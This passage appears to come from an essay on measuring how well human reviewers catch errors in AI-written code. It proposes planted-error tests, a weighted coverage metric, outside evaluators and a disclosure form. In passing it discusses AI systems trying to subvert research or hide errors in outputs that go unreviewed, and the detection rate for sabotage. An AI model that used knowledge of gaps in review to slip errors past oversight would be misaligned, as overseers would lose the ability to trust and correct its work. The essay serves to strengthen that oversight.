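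Bundling changes has the same effect as dropping them. If an AI agent submits the 100 unopened changes as one large change, the total falls to 901 outputs and weighted coverage rises to 32%. Weighting each output by the number of errors it is expected to contain fixes this, because the bundle then counts as much as the 100 separate changes did.

If a program assigns planted errors in proportion to each reviewer's workload, the organisation can't test only its best people. The organisation should also report what share of its reviews the test covered and how many results are missing.

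The last trick relies only on chance. The small test's result has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, and the highest of four such results is too high by about that much on average. Chan and colleagues warn that organisations with strong detection rates might share them selectively to show how mature their oversight is. The remedy is to announce the test dates in advance and publish every result, including those from tests that went wrong.

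### Effects on the reviewers

Even if an organisation publishes only the total, the test gives it a score for every reviewer. Managers may be tempted to use these scores in performance reviews, which would be unfair with small samples. If two reviewers both have a detection probability of 60% and each sees 20 planted errors, their scores will differ by at least 20 percentage points about a quarter of the time.

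Taking away part of reviewers' bonuses for each missed error could also distort the measurement, because it gives them a reason to flag anything slightly suspicious and to warn each other about errors they recognise as planted. Targets for speed give them a reason to flag less. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2016 to 2019, an Australian system known as Robodebt automatically issued debt notices to people on welfare. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them on without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

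Reviewers may follow their employer's interests even without a target. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them. Someone reviewing AI-written code the day before a launch can probably guess that the company would prefer an approval.

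Some accountability seems to help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. They therefore propose audits that have consequences. If staff can't explain a contribution, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it, but the audit result wouldn't lead to discipline or affect anyone's performance review.

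A similar rule would suit planted errors. A low hit rate could trigger a second review of that week's outputs, and each reviewer's own score could go only to that reviewer, as feedback. Somebody would still have to look into extreme cases, like the reviewer in an earlier example who caught 1 of 20. But management decides the workload, and a reviewer assigned 120 outputs in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. The EDPS similarly argues that when an overseer misses an alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than the person could handle.

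Chan and colleagues point out that recording review times also raises privacy concerns. Publishing team averages avoids most of them, though an average for a team of two or three still reveals a lot about each person.

### One number or several

The main argument for a single number is that review coverage is already one. It is easy to quote, so a page of technical measures is unlikely to replace it. An organisation that publishes ten measures can also highlight whichever one improved. A composite makes this harder, and it rewards sensible trade-offs, such as reviewing fewer outputs but reading them properly.

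The argument against a composite figure is that very different situations can produce the same number. Suppose one organisation reviews every output and catches 29% of the errors in each. Another catches every error in 29% of its outputs and never reviews the rest. Both have a weighted coverage of 29%. But an AI system that tried to hide an error, and could tell which outputs go unreviewed, would succeed every time at the second organisation and face a 29% chance of being caught at the first.

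Readers may also want different weights. A bank that buys AI-written software might care almost entirely about security flaws. It can calculate its own figure from the hit rate for each error class, but it can't recover those rates from the composite. So the organisation should publish the hit rates as well, and use the same formula in every report to calculate the composite from them.

People who compile health statistics have faced this choice for decades. Tanahashi (1978), in *Health Service Coverage and Its Evaluation*, divided coverage into five stages: whether a service is available, whether people can get to it, whether they find it acceptable, whether they use it, and whether the care is effective. People drop out at every stage, so the share who visit a clinic can be far higher than the share who benefit. Researchers now use the term "effective coverage" for measures that adjust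 the reach of a service for its quality.

Researchers have used the term "effective coverage" for different adjustments. A study might check whether the clinic had the right equipment, whether staff followed the guidelines or whether patients recovered, and these checks can give very different results for the same clinics. Marsh, Muzigaba and colleagues (2020), in *Effective coverage measurement in maternal, newborn, child, and adolescent health and nutrition*, proposed a standard sequence of named steps, from everyone who needs the service to those whose health improves.

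Another problem is that reach and quality usually come from different data. Household surveys show who visited a clinic, while separate inspections show how good the clinics were, so researchers have to guess the quality of care each person received. Suppose 90% of mothers visit one of two clinics. The busy one sees 80% of them and gives adequate care in 40% of visits, and the quiet one sees the rest and gives adequate care in 90%. Multiplying 90% by the two clinics' average quality, 65%, gives an effective coverage of 59%. The true figure is 45%, because most mothers go to the worse clinic.

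The same mistake is easy to make with reviewers. If one person approves most of the queue in a hurry and four colleagues each review a few outputs carefully, the average of their five hit rates will be much too high. The organisation should weight each reviewer's hit rate by the number of outputs they reviewed.

Having equipment also doesn't establish quality, though it is a tempting substitute because it is easy to count. A blood pressure monitor may sit unused in a cupboard, just as a reviewer with a training certificate may still miss errors.

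A sequence of steps is probably the best format for AI work too. In the example, reviewers opened 90% of the outputs, would catch an error in 29% of them, and would see it corrected in 23%, if developers fix 80% of what reviewers flag. The biggest loss is between opening an output and noticing its error, which review coverage doesn't measure.

### What AI companies and regulators measure

No AI company seems to publish a detection probability for its human reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues searched more broadly for any metric that shows whether staff understand what their AI agents produce, and found that no leading company had published one by October 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI do report how productive their staff are with AI and how often people intervene in an agent's work. But people may intervene because they read the code and found a flaw, or only because they noticed that the program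 crashed.

Anthropic has also reported that, as of August 2026, Claude leads 26% of its research and development work. On the company's scale, leading means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work, so a ten-second approval would satisfy it.

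Two of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose are similar to the components of weighted coverage. One is the detection rate, the share of instructed sabotage that a company's oversight catches. They rate its feasibility as low to moderate because it requires a realistic copy of the company's systems and a log of every attempt and detection. The rate would combine detections by automated monitors and by people, so a company would have to separate the two to learn how much its reviewers catch.

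The other metric is how researchers divide their time, including the share they spend reviewing AI-generated outputs. Chan and colleagues rate it as moderately feasible and list it among the best metrics for companies to start with when tracking oversight. Software would monitor researchers' screens and classify what they are doing.

The share of time spent on review doesn't show how much time each output gets. A researcher who spends a quarter of a 40-hour week on review has 600 minutes for it, or 20 minutes for each of 30 outputs. If AI multiplied the number of outputs by 20, the share would still be 25%, but each output would get one minute and the reviews would be almost worthless. Companies could easily fix this by also reporting the number of outputs.

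Chan and colleagues also recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. This might persuade companies to share embarrassing results. But the four metrics they suggest for it don't include the detection rate or time allocation. One of the four is the number of times AI systems tried to subvert the company's research, which is hard to interpret without a detection rate. Five known incidents would imply about 10 attempts if the company catches half of them and about 100 if it catches 5%.

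Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. This requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until as late as December 2027 for such uses, so companies may not have to comply yet. Most AI systems that write code for their own developers would probably not count as high-risk. Still, Article 14 is one of the few laws whose enforcers will have to decide whether human review works.

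Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of testing human oversight. An auditor could use a checklist to check whether overseers have been trained and told about the tendency to trust AI too much, and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly.

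Checklists are cheap, but a company can pass one without catching any errors. Empirical tests measure whether people catch errors, but they require expertise in experiments on people, and the results may not hold in other contexts. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for instance after every update to the AI system or every change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, perhaps by running an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result.

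A checklist used first can give a clear but wrong result. The team that approved each output in ten seconds could have trained reviewers, a warning about overtrust and a working reject button. It would pass the checklist, and nobody would test it further. It seems better to give everyone a small planted-error test, then a larger one where the first result is poor. Even 10 planted errors are usually enough to tell a 10% hit rate from a 70% one.

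The EDPS goes further towards publication, though it says its paper isn't a legal interpretation. It recommends regular external audits of both the people and the technology. It also presents principles from the legal scholar Johann Laux, under which organisations would share the results of empirical tests of human oversight and make clear whether the oversight is genuine or only symbolic. It describes airports' planted threat images too, mainly as a way to keep people alert, but the same images could supply the test results that it wants organisations to publish.

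One of its examples shows why audits need planted errors or something similar. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have trusted it blindly, but if the system was right 95% of the time, officers who caught every mistake would also have agreed with it in 95% of cases. An auditor can't use the agreement rate to tell perfect review from almost none without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

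### Who could hold the planted errors

An organisation that chooses its own planted errors, tests its own staff and publishes its own result is asking for a lot of trust. An outsider could choose the errors and keep the list instead. The outsider would need to know the organisation's code well enough to write realistic errors, be able to put them into the live queue, and have the right to publish an unflattering result.

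Until autumn 2026, no outsider had this kind of access to the leading AI companies. Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announces agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

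Publishing terms differ between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. At OpenAI, each assessor works within an agreed scope, and the company can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. An assessor there could presumably run a planted-error test only if the agreed scope included one.

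Both arrangements improve on what came before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claims for METR under older terms, which let the company block the whole review. Anthropic neither blocked it nor redacted anything. But readers of a favourable review can't tell how many unfavourable ones a veto has stopped, so even an unused veto makes published results less convincing.

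The first results under the new terms are mixed. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So evaluators can publish a disagreement. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

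METR was at least allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Whoever runs a planted-error test should have the same rights.

Redaction is probably less of a problem for a hit rate than for most evidence about AI research. It is hard to see how a competitor could speed up its work by learning that Anthropic's reviewers catch 29% of errors. A breakdown that reveals specific ways to get past oversight would be riskier to publish than a total, as Chan and colleagues note. A company could reasonably withhold the individual errors, and perhaps the hit rates for different kinds of sabotage, while the evaluator published everything else.

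It is harder to say whether the evaluators could hold the planted errors. The announced terms don't provide for this, though they don't seem to forbid it, and Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company's commitment includes testing human understanding. Putting faults into a company's code is also very different from reading it. Somebody at the company would have to block any planted error that reviewers approved, and that person would know which changes were planted.

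A workable compromise might be for the evaluator to write the errors and choose when to plant them, while one or two security staff with no role in review run the block. The evaluator could then compare hit rates before and after each planted error became known to anyone inside. This leaves some risk of a leak, but much less than if the review team's managers ran the test.

The evaluator should also check the records that the composite depends on. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. If a share f of the items would fail, the chance that n audits find one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For review logs, this means that if 10% of the reviews recorded as careful never happened, 22 random checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If 5% never happened, the same chance takes 45 checks.

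In each check, the evaluator could ask the reviewer to explain the change at short notice and without AI help, as in the proposed audits. Someone who spent twenty minutes on a change last week should be able to say roughly what it does. Short notice matters because a reviewer who had never studied the change could do so with a few days' warning.

Another weak point is that an evaluator who depends on a company for income or continued access has a reason to choose easy errors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Bodkin and colleagues consider mandatory audits a strong safeguard against this incentive if the company can't choose its auditor. Without such audits, a second evaluator could periodically plant its own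 errors, and a large difference between the two hit rates would be a warning sign.

There is also no agreement yet on what evaluators should report. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove.

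Weighted coverage could be a narrow claim of this kind. A company that reports 29% with an interval of 20% to 41% is predicting what a second test would find, and an evaluator who measured 8% would show that something was wrong. The figure would still provide little evidence about whether an AI system is trying to escape human control, which is Cotra's main concern.

Comparing companies would require running the same test at each one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, is a partial precedent. METR designed the assessment to be repeated regularly, but the companies approved which non-public information it disclosed. A shared library of planted errors would be fairer than four separate ones, although it would fit some companies better than others because each company's AI makes different mistakes.

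### A model disclosure

A company that published all this voluntarily might look worse than a competitor that reported 90% review coverage and nothing else. Customers or regulators would probably have to ask for it, and a short standard form would make that easier.

The form below uses the numbers from the example. The five-minute dividing line, the test on sound outputs and the evaluator's details are invented to complete it. The count of remaining errors uses the adjusted figure and allows for flagged errors that nobody corrected.

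| Item | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Outputs counted | All 1,000 code changes that the AI system produced this quarter, with no exclusions |
| Review coverage | 90% (400 reviewed for at least five minutes, 500 for less, 100 unopened) |
| Planted errors caught | 12 of 20 in the longer reviews and 2 of 20 in the shorter ones |
| Weighted coverage | 29% (95% interval 20% to 41%), with equal weights because error rates were similar across the groups |
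| Adjusted for real errors | 22% (12% to 34%), based on an expert's recheck of 200 approved outputs |
| False alarm rate | 5% (2% to 14%), from 3 of 60 outputs known to be sound |
| Flagged errors corrected | 80% |
| Errors remaining | About 41 of an estimated 50 |
| Not tested | Deliberate sabotage, and unfairness that shows up only across many outputs |
| Who ran the test | An outside evaluator, paid by the company, chose the errors and kept the list; the company redacted nothing and had no veto |
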